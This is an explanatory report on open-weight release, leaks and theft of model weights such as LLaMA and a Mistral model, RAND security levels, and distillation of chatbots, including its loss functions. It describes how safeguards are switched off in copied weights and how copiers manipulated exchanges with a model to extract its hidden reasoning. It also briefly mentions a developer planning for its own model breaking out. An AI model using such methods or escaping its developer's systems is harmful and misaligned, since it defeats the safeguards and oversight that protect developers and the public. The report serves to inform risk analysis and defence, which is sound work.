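# Open release and unauthorised copying of capable chatbots: misuse risks and developers' control

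## How a chatbot is made public and how it can be copied

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. People use chatbots to write software, draft letters and analyse documents, and companies increasingly give them long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen, so developers try to control what their chatbots will help with, and for whom.

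Developers' control over a chatbot depends a good deal on where the program runs. Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app and never have a copy of the program. Some developers publish the central part of their chatbot as a file that anyone may download. Sometimes a chatbot, or a close imitation of it, ends up on other people's computers without the developer's permission.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

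Every chatbot is built around a model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. To answer a request, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. It combines these with the weights by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. This probability is written P(next token | text so far; w), where w stands for the weights. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a probability close to one. The software picks a token in line with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds.

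Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough hardware can get the same answers as the developer. The hardware is an obstacle for the largest models. Ergo, a model that Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. The software directory TrustList's *Ergo launch* puts the download at between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes, depending on how precisely the file records each number. An ordinary external hard drive can store that, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several specialised chips.

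The weights begin as random numbers. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. This training is expensive. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, costs far less. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters. Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant. People rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they rated highly.

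Safeguards are measures against harmful use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research with advisers from 30 countries, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. During training, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training text, or fine-tune the model until it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. When the model goes into a product, the developer can add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Once the product is in use, staff and software can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

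Refusals learned in training are stored in a model's weights, so they are copied along with the file. Filters and account checks are separate from the weights and run on the computers of whoever operates the model. A developer may publish filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off. Even on the developer's own machines, the full set of safeguards doesn't stop every attack. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in 2025, skilled attackers who had ten attempts still got through about half the time.

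### Degrees of access

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner company, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. There are several steps between a model that only its developer's staff can use and one released with everything needed to rebuild it, and the developer's powers change at each step.

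| Degree of access | What the developer can see | What it can block | How it can correct the model | Whether it can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use | Any person or request | At once | Yes |
| Selected partners | Requests and who sends them | Any partner or request | At once, for all partners | Yes |
| Paid API | Requests, account and payment details | Requests and accounts | At once, for all customers | Yes |
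| Free public chat | Conversations, often little about the person | Requests and accounts, though a banned user may return under another name | At once, for all users | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Download counts | Nothing on other people's computers | By publishing a new version, which holders may ignore | Only its own download page; copies remain |
| Full release with data and code | Download counts | Nothing on other people's computers | As with downloadable weights | As with downloadable weights; others can also rebuild the model |

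The big break comes between the fourth row and the fifth. Above it the entries describe what a developer is able to do, which may be more than it does. Amazon, for instance, also hosts Ergo on its own cloud service and, according to TrustList, keeps none of the customers' data there. An API also shows its operator less than one might think. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that hosts can monitor usage but have only a narrow view of what their customers finally do with the answers. (Their framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.)

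One model can be on two rows at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users, at $8 per million input tokens through the API. Mythos comes without those safeguards, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, and only organisations that Anthropic has authorised can use it. This arrangement works only while Anthropic runs the model itself. If both groups had the weights, the only difference between them would be the time Fable's users needed to undo some fine-tuning and leave out a filter.

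A model can also move down the table in steps. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used that time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary barrier with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations have to register before they can use the models most capable of such attacks. Two weeks of partner access can reveal faults while there is still time to fix them, but it can't address uses that people only think of after the weights are released.

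### Open-weight and open source

Newspapers and companies often call downloadable models "open source". In software, where the term comes from, it means that the code is public and a standard licence lets anyone change and share it. Most AI models called open source do not come with the equivalent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has written one for AI that requires more than weights. Even *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), a celebration of Chinese "open-source" models in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, explains that the phrase mostly means open weights.

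Licences also differ. Z.ai published a smaller model related to GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows nearly any use, while Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo.

The missing training data are a serious loss for a scientist who wants to know what a model learned from. They matter much less to someone who wants to misuse the model, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune it. "Open-weight" is therefore the more useful term when the subject is control.

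### Why an open release is final

A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem.

Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the hosted model that then powered ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when their paper was written. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected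 version and asked users to switch, but the old copies would still have worked. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that removing a model from the main download sites makes it harder to find, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

A cautious developer, it seems, should host a model first and release the weights later, since waiting lets it still choose either. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has done roughly this, though for days rather than months. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It is doubtful whether a developer can learn much in twelve days. Tse and colleagues reach the stricter conclusion that a developer should stop and reconsider at a lower level of dangerous capability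 for an open release than for a hosted one, because nearly all the later controls disappear once the weights are public.

The finality of open release is also part of its appeal. In June 2026 the United States government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to its own citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. One day after the restriction, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive. A firm in Jakarta that had built its product on Fable 5 could suddenly lose access to the model. If it had built on downloaded weights, neither the developer nor a foreign government could have cut off its access.

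### Copying without permission

An unauthorised copy is a model that someone has obtained or reproduced against its developer's terms, through a leak, theft or distillation. In a leak, a person with legitimate access to the weights passes them on, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a model that the American company Meta had meant for approved researchers. In a theft, an intruder or a dishonest employee takes the weights from the developer's computers. In distillation, the copier sends a hosted model many requests and trains another model on the answers, without needing access to the weights. American developers accuse several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

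A public leak moves a hosted model to the fifth row of the table, but the developer has not chosen the timing or had a chance to prepare the model for release. A theft may leave the developer worse off still, because if the thief keeps the file private, there is no download count and the developer may not even know that a copy exists. Distillation leaves the original model in place, with all its filters and account checks working, but it produces a second set of weights, similar in ability to some degree, over which the original developer never had any technical control.

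### Hosted and open-weight models in December 2026

The most capable models available to the public are hosted only. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon next. Claude Fable 5.2 appeared two weeks later and led the hosted models on 3 December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares the same firm's scores over time. Raschka adds that companies may have reached such scores earlier with models they keep to themselves. Those models would belong in the first row of the table.

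Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on that date, about three months behind the hosted leaders. Most of its main rivals are also Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and the Qwen family from the online retailer Alibaba. Ergo led the American open-weight models. When Ergo launched, Amazon compared it with Meta's Muse Spark Open and with Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted in July with an open-weight model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

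People's Daily cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. The state news agency's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) puts their share of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing models, at 41 per cent. Both outlets have an interest in reporting a national success. Download counts also don't show how many people use the models, since one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times.

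Giving away a costly model can still make business sense. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, suggests that open weights let such a company spread its model on other firms' hardware. Nvidia expects open models to help it sell more chips. Amazon (2026) reports that customers want to run a model on their own machines or adapt it with their own data. According to Tse and colleagues, outside researchers can examine the inside of an open model, which they cannot do through an API alone.

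The debate about risk also involves commercial interests. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a summary on the news site Newsroom America, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to build more open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who urges caution. Anthropic had just published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Huang sells the chips that open models run on, and Amodei sells access to hosted models that compete with them. Neither man is wrong just because he has a commercial interest. But we need evidence to judge the benefits and risks of openness and how much control developers keep once someone else has a copy, and much of that evidence comes from companies with a stake in the answer.

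## How model weights leak or are stolen

Two leaks of model weights from leading developers are publicly known: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither case shows any public sign of a break-in. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders they trusted, and somebody passed them on.

### The LLaMA leak

In early 2023 most of the strongest language models were available only as hosted services, which limited what outside researchers could study. To let them study more, on 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Academics, industrial laboratories and people in government and civil society could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Successful applicants could download the weights under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports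 that LLaMA beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

The arrangement lasted a week, until a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent of the whole family of models on 3 March. A torrent lets people share a large file without a central server, because everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others. The file stays available for as long as anyone keeps sharing it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own page on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code.

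Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the scheme as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company didn't say who had passed on the files. Copies also came from sources other than the torrent. The programmer shawwn (2023), who published a LLaMA download project on GitHub, told a reporter that the files had come from Facebook, not 4chan.

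Meta then turned to copyright law, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. Within days it was asking websites to remove copies, and the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. The best documented request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March about a single project, shawwn's. But any GitHub user can copy, or "fork", a public project into their own account, and hundreds had forked this one. The contractor had looked at a sample of the forks and stated that all or most of them also infringed. Because the network had more than 100 projects, GitHub acted on that statement without requiring separate complaints and applied the notice to all 403 projects.

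The single takedown notice removed 403 projects, all of them on GitHub, but made almost no difference to who could get the model. Such notices work on a host that can be identified and has something to lose. GitHub had no power over the torrent, which ran between private computers and had been circulating for 17 days, and no website could delete copies already on people's hard drives.

Meta's restrictions on LLaMA also affected people who obey rules. The Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca withheld their weights while they talked to Meta. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it.

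### What people did with the copies

Enthusiasts had LLaMA running almost at once. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a 4 March post by one who reported loading the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Someone else ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a chip made for data centres. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, connected the same version to the chat service Discord, where people prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said his copy was a legitimate download. If so, tighter control of the torrent would not have prevented that misuse.

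Three months later, American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the protections around the release "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

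Many people expected this kind of fraud. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote after the leak, as quoted in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually by email. It is hard to establish whether this happened. The senators had a motive to list every known abuse, yet their examples of LLaMA in use were automated profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder and the troubling answers that led Stanford to take down its Alpaca demonstration. They gave no count of spam or phishing messages. *Runaway LLaMA* judged that earlier open models had done more good than harm "so far", also without a count.

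The harm caused by the LLaMA leak would be difficult to measure. A phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and the senators noted that criminals were already using ChatGPT for phishing. A rise in such emails after March 2023 would not show that LLaMA caused it, so the leak is weak evidence about how much damage a leaked model does.

### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, an unknown user, "Miqu Dev", uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*). According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best openly released model, in early tests by users, and was second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. People wondered whether Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt.

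A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a different explanation, VentureBeat reported. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had built the model quickly, by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with a few selected clients.

The leaked file had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model or trace a copy to the customer who received it. A watermark may deter a customer who fears being caught, but it did not prevent this leak and could not undo it. Mistral was perhaps lucky that the model was already old by then.

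### The arithmetic of copying

A company may spend tens of millions of dollars on training a model that anyone can copy during a lunch break. If a model has N weights and the file records each of them with b bits, the file takes up N × b / 8 bytes, because a byte is eight bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. For the largest LLaMA the sum is

65 billion × 16 / 8 = 130 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes (GB).

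Quantising the weights, which means rounding them so that each needs fewer bits, makes the file smaller. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 possible values, and the same model shrinks to 32.5 GB. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but often less than one might expect. The Mistral file that did so well in users' tests, for example, was quantised.

The download time in seconds is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The table assumes a speed of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have. Real downloads take somewhat longer. The last two rows of the table are for Amazon's Ergo.

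| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | File size | Download at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 13-billion version | 13 billion | 16 | 26 GB | 3.5 minutes |
| LLaMA, 13-billion version | 13 billion | 4 | 6.5 GB | 52 seconds |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 4 | 32.5 GB | 4 minutes |
| Ergo, smallest file | 1.1 trillion | about 4.6 | 626 GB | 83 minutes |
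| Ergo, largest file | 1.1 trillion | about 16 | 2,220 GB | 4 hours 56 minutes |

Ergo would take 550 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight. The published file is bigger, presumably because Amazon keeps some weights at higher precision and the file also has to record how the others were rounded.

Copying a large model of 2026 takes an afternoon, compared with minutes for LLaMA, which is still no great obstacle. Running it is harder, because a computer must hold all the weights in fast memory, with room left to work, to answer at a useful speed. One enthusiast needed 22 GB to run the smallest LLaMA, whose weights take 14 GB at 16 bits. The 65-billion-parameter version takes 130 GB at 16 bits, and an A100 has at most 80 GB, so whoever ran that version on a single A100 must have quantised it first.

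Eight A100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which would hold Ergo's smallest file but leave almost no room for running it. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips has 1,128 GB, which is ample. The largest file would need at least two such servers. One server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is affordable for a mid-sized company, a university or a rich criminal group, but not for a hobbyist. The chips can also be rented. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $24 an hour, or about $1,150 for a weekend. Someone who wants to use Ergo briefly for a specific purpose could pay that from savings, though the rental company would then have a customer record.

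### What a thief would have to get past

The standard work on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They explain why theft is attractive by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of using it. The computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while they estimated that using a similar model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. For $78 million, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen model, without filters or monitoring.

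Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six in government national security. They used these interviews and records of past attacks to list 38 routes by which someone could gain access to a company's weights. Some are ordinary, such as outdated software or a password that an employee gives away. Others are more extreme, such as planted job candidates, extortion and armed break-ins. The experts rated each route's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

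| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each defence belongs to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are probably open only to attackers at SL4 and SL5, so a company could meet SL3 in full without having done anything about those eight.

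The ratings are educated opinion. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but much less about states, so the ratings for the upper levels, which matter most for the strongest models, are the least well supported. Each rating also describes a single operation, and a determined attacker will try more than once. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

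The large size of model weights helps a developer prevent their theft, though it hardly protects an open-weight model. Nobody can memorise two terabytes, and a company can limit how fast data leaves its computers. If outgoing traffic were capped at 10 megabits per second, Ergo's largest file would take more than 20 days to leave, which would give security staff time to notice. Engineers' know-how is not protected in this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a sequel about the methods behind the models, observes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of those methods.

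Other defences limit who can access the weights directly. Most staff who work with a model need its answers, and few need to read the file, so RAND recommends interfaces that let people use the weights but not copy them. Cutting the computers off from the outside world, as armies do with their most secret networks, is harder because a hosted model has to answer customers at all hours. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 possible for American developers, and considers it an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at that level. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists, but getting from that document to a working data centre will take much more work.

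These defences protect a developer's own computers and would have done little to help Meta in 2023 or Mistral in 2024. Once a company has sent the weights to researchers or customers, their security depends on the least careful recipient, so the simplest precaution is to send out fewer copies. RAND's list of 38 routes does include less secure extra copies and suppliers with access.

### What developers claim about their own security

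No leading developer claims it could keep out a determined state. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were well behind. The estimate was a personal impression from dealing with the companies, which do not publish such ratings.

Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. It calls the safeguards for its strongest models ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is a different standard from RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the company's report lists cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies as attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself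 included, can yet stop the excluded attackers.

The report also names ten controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, and the company limits how much data can flow out. Anthropic gives caveats on six of the ten but has blacked them out and does not say which six they are. It has a fair reason, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but outsiders have to take the company's word on how well the controls work.

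According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a general effort to strengthen its security in April 2026, after it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It limited standing access to systems that hold weights to fewer staff and automated accounts, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless it is approved, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That same month, contractors at outside firms obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not give them its weights. Anthropic now also plans for the possibility that one of its own models will break out of the company's systems.

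OpenAI has disclosed more about its hiring than about its computers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company has recruited from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that other employees cannot enter. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so.

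The Financial Times published another, less flattering account on 4 December 2026. According to the summary by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the security reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because reviewers who cannot see the controls may miss good ones as easily as bad ones.

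Anthropic's August report put capable states out of scope, so the company and its critics agree that it has not reached SL4. They disagree about whether it has fully reached SL3. Excluding sophisticated insiders counts against it, because RAND expects SL3 to deal with at least some insiders. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to make the same comparison.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

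In the 2024 RAND study, Nevo and colleagues reported one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time had permanently leaked, referring to LLaMA and the Mistral model. The accounts from late 2026 describe fake applicants, weak defences and a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Thiergart's example of a real loss was an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

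A lack of public reports is decent evidence against theft by criminals but poor evidence against theft by states. A criminal gang that stole a famous model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and the public would soon hear of it. A state would do better to keep quiet and run the model on its own computers. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Skilled intruders also often stay inside a network undetected for years.

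The temptation to steal weights is likely to grow, for several reasons that Anthropic gives in its August report, as summarised by rud.is. Developers keep adding computers at new suppliers, some with worse security than others, and models improve faster than defences do. As companies check customers more strictly and make it harder to train a rival model on their chatbot's answers, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison. For now, training on the answers is the easier way to get an approximate copy, since it requires no break-in or dishonest employee.

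## Copying a chatbot by training on its answers

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from answers given by another (the teacher). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, presents the method as a cheap way to move skills from a large model into a smaller one with little loss of performance. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers routinely distil their own models to offer customers faster, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

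A student model is a less exact copy of its teacher than a stolen weights file. Its weights differ from the teacher's, its size and design may differ too, and it tends to be weakest on subjects the copier's questions didn't cover. How much of the teacher's ability it gains depends on what output the copier can get from the teacher.

### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a company wants a model that is good at repairing software. It first chooses prompts, perhaps 100,000 bug reports from public projects. The choice matters because a student model improves mostly on the kinds of task in its training data. A single prompt may look innocent, like the one reproduced in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such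 prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Next, a script sends every prompt to the teacher through its API, often several times, because the answers vary. Four tries at each bug would give 400,000 answers. The company then throws out refusals and duplicates, runs each proposed repair against the project's own tests, and keeps those that pass. If the teacher succeeds half the time, 200,000 working repairs are left, so the student trains on better answers than the teacher gives on average. Finally, the company fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

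Fine-tuning needs a measure of error, called a loss, which the training software reduces by adjusting the student's weights. The copier would ideally see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Write T(v) for the teacher's probability for a token v at some point in the text, and S(v) for the student's. The usual loss at that point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, summed over all tokens v:

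KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) × ln [T(v) / S(v)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they move apart. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and everything else 0.02, while the student gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If we treat "everything else" as one token, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.08 × ln 0.2 + 0.02 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Training the student to reduce this number corrects its probabilities for all the options at once, including how likely it should consider the wrong answer "Sydney".

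An outsider usually sees only the text. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on that the teacher wrote:

L = −Σ ln S(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss at that point is −ln 0.50, or 0.69, and training makes "Canberra" more likely. This doesn't show the student that "Sydney" is a common error and "Tuesday" is not. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?*, an article on a software vendor's blog, calls what the student receives in this case the "shadow" of the teacher's reasoning.

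This is fair for one answer but too pessimistic for millions of them. If the copier asked the same question many times, the teacher would write "Sydney" in about 8 per cent of its answers, and the average loss would equal the divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Both methods therefore push the student towards the same result, but training on text takes many more examples to get there, which is one reason these campaigns are so large.

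### The teacher as examiner

A teacher can also score the student's own attempts instead of writing answers for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple program can score a sum or a piece of code, but scoring a legal letter takes judgement, which a strong chatbot can provide cheaply. The copier sends the chatbot the task, the student's attempt and a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each.

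Imagine that the student writes four letters, which the teacher scores 9, 6, 5 and 4. The average is 6. One common method uses the loss

L = −Σ (scoreᵢ − average) × ln S(letterᵢ)

Reducing it makes the first letter more likely and the last two less likely, and has no direct effect on the second. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which a set of perfect letters would not provide. A score is also only a few tokens long, so a copier can get more help than the amount of text it collects suggests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as an examiner in this way.

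### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Many recent models write out a long reasoning trace before they give a final answer. Suppose the answer to a hard maths problem is 204. Training a student model on the answer alone makes it more likely to output "204" for that problem, but does almost nothing to help it solve others. A trace of 3,000 tokens divides the solution into small steps, and the student can learn to predict each step from the one before. The trace also contains habits that carry over to other problems, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.

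OpenAI and Anthropic therefore tend to show customers a summary and hide the full trace. OpenAI tested how much difference this makes in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. It trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, first by imitation and then with a little reinforcement learning. The models given exact traces did better than those given summaries, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

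OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide traces, but outside research also supports the claim that they are valuable for training. Researchers have trained a separate model to reconstruct a full trace from a summary and an answer. A small student model trained on these reconstructions solved about half of a set of maths problems, compared with about a sixth for one trained on the summaries and answers. In some cases the reconstructions worked better than the real traces, which include dead ends. These results suggest that hiding traces protects less against copying than one might hope.

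Copiers have also tried to obtain reasoning traces. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The reconstruction may differ from Claude's original reasoning, but it only has to lead to the right answer to be useful for training a student model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been extracting hidden reasoning since early July 2026. They did this without breaking its encryption or getting into a database, by manipulating their exchanges with the model so that it repeated the reasoning in a form they could read.

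### From Alpaca to reasoning models

The best-known early case was Alpaca, the chatbot that Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. They took 175 example tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 similar tasks with answers. Generating the data cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, the researchers preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

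In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), published two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a few hundred dollars could buy a rival to a leading chatbot, as had seemed possible. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, using between 300,000 and 150 million tokens. Human raters found the fine-tuned models competitive with ChatGPT. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data covered that kind of task heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which impressed the raters, but their facts were often wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models, meaning models trained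 on a great deal of text but not yet fine-tuned.

Since then, the companies accused of distillation have built strong base models, so the models they train on a chatbot's answers start with much more knowledge than LLaMA had. Traces let a copier collect methods as well as answers. The amount of data has also grown, from millions of tokens to billions.

DeepSeek supplied some of the best public evidence that distillation now transfers ability. In January 2025 it published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning traces, to train several smaller models. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, which it could not have done by copying R1's style alone. The same Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher,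 solved 47 per cent.

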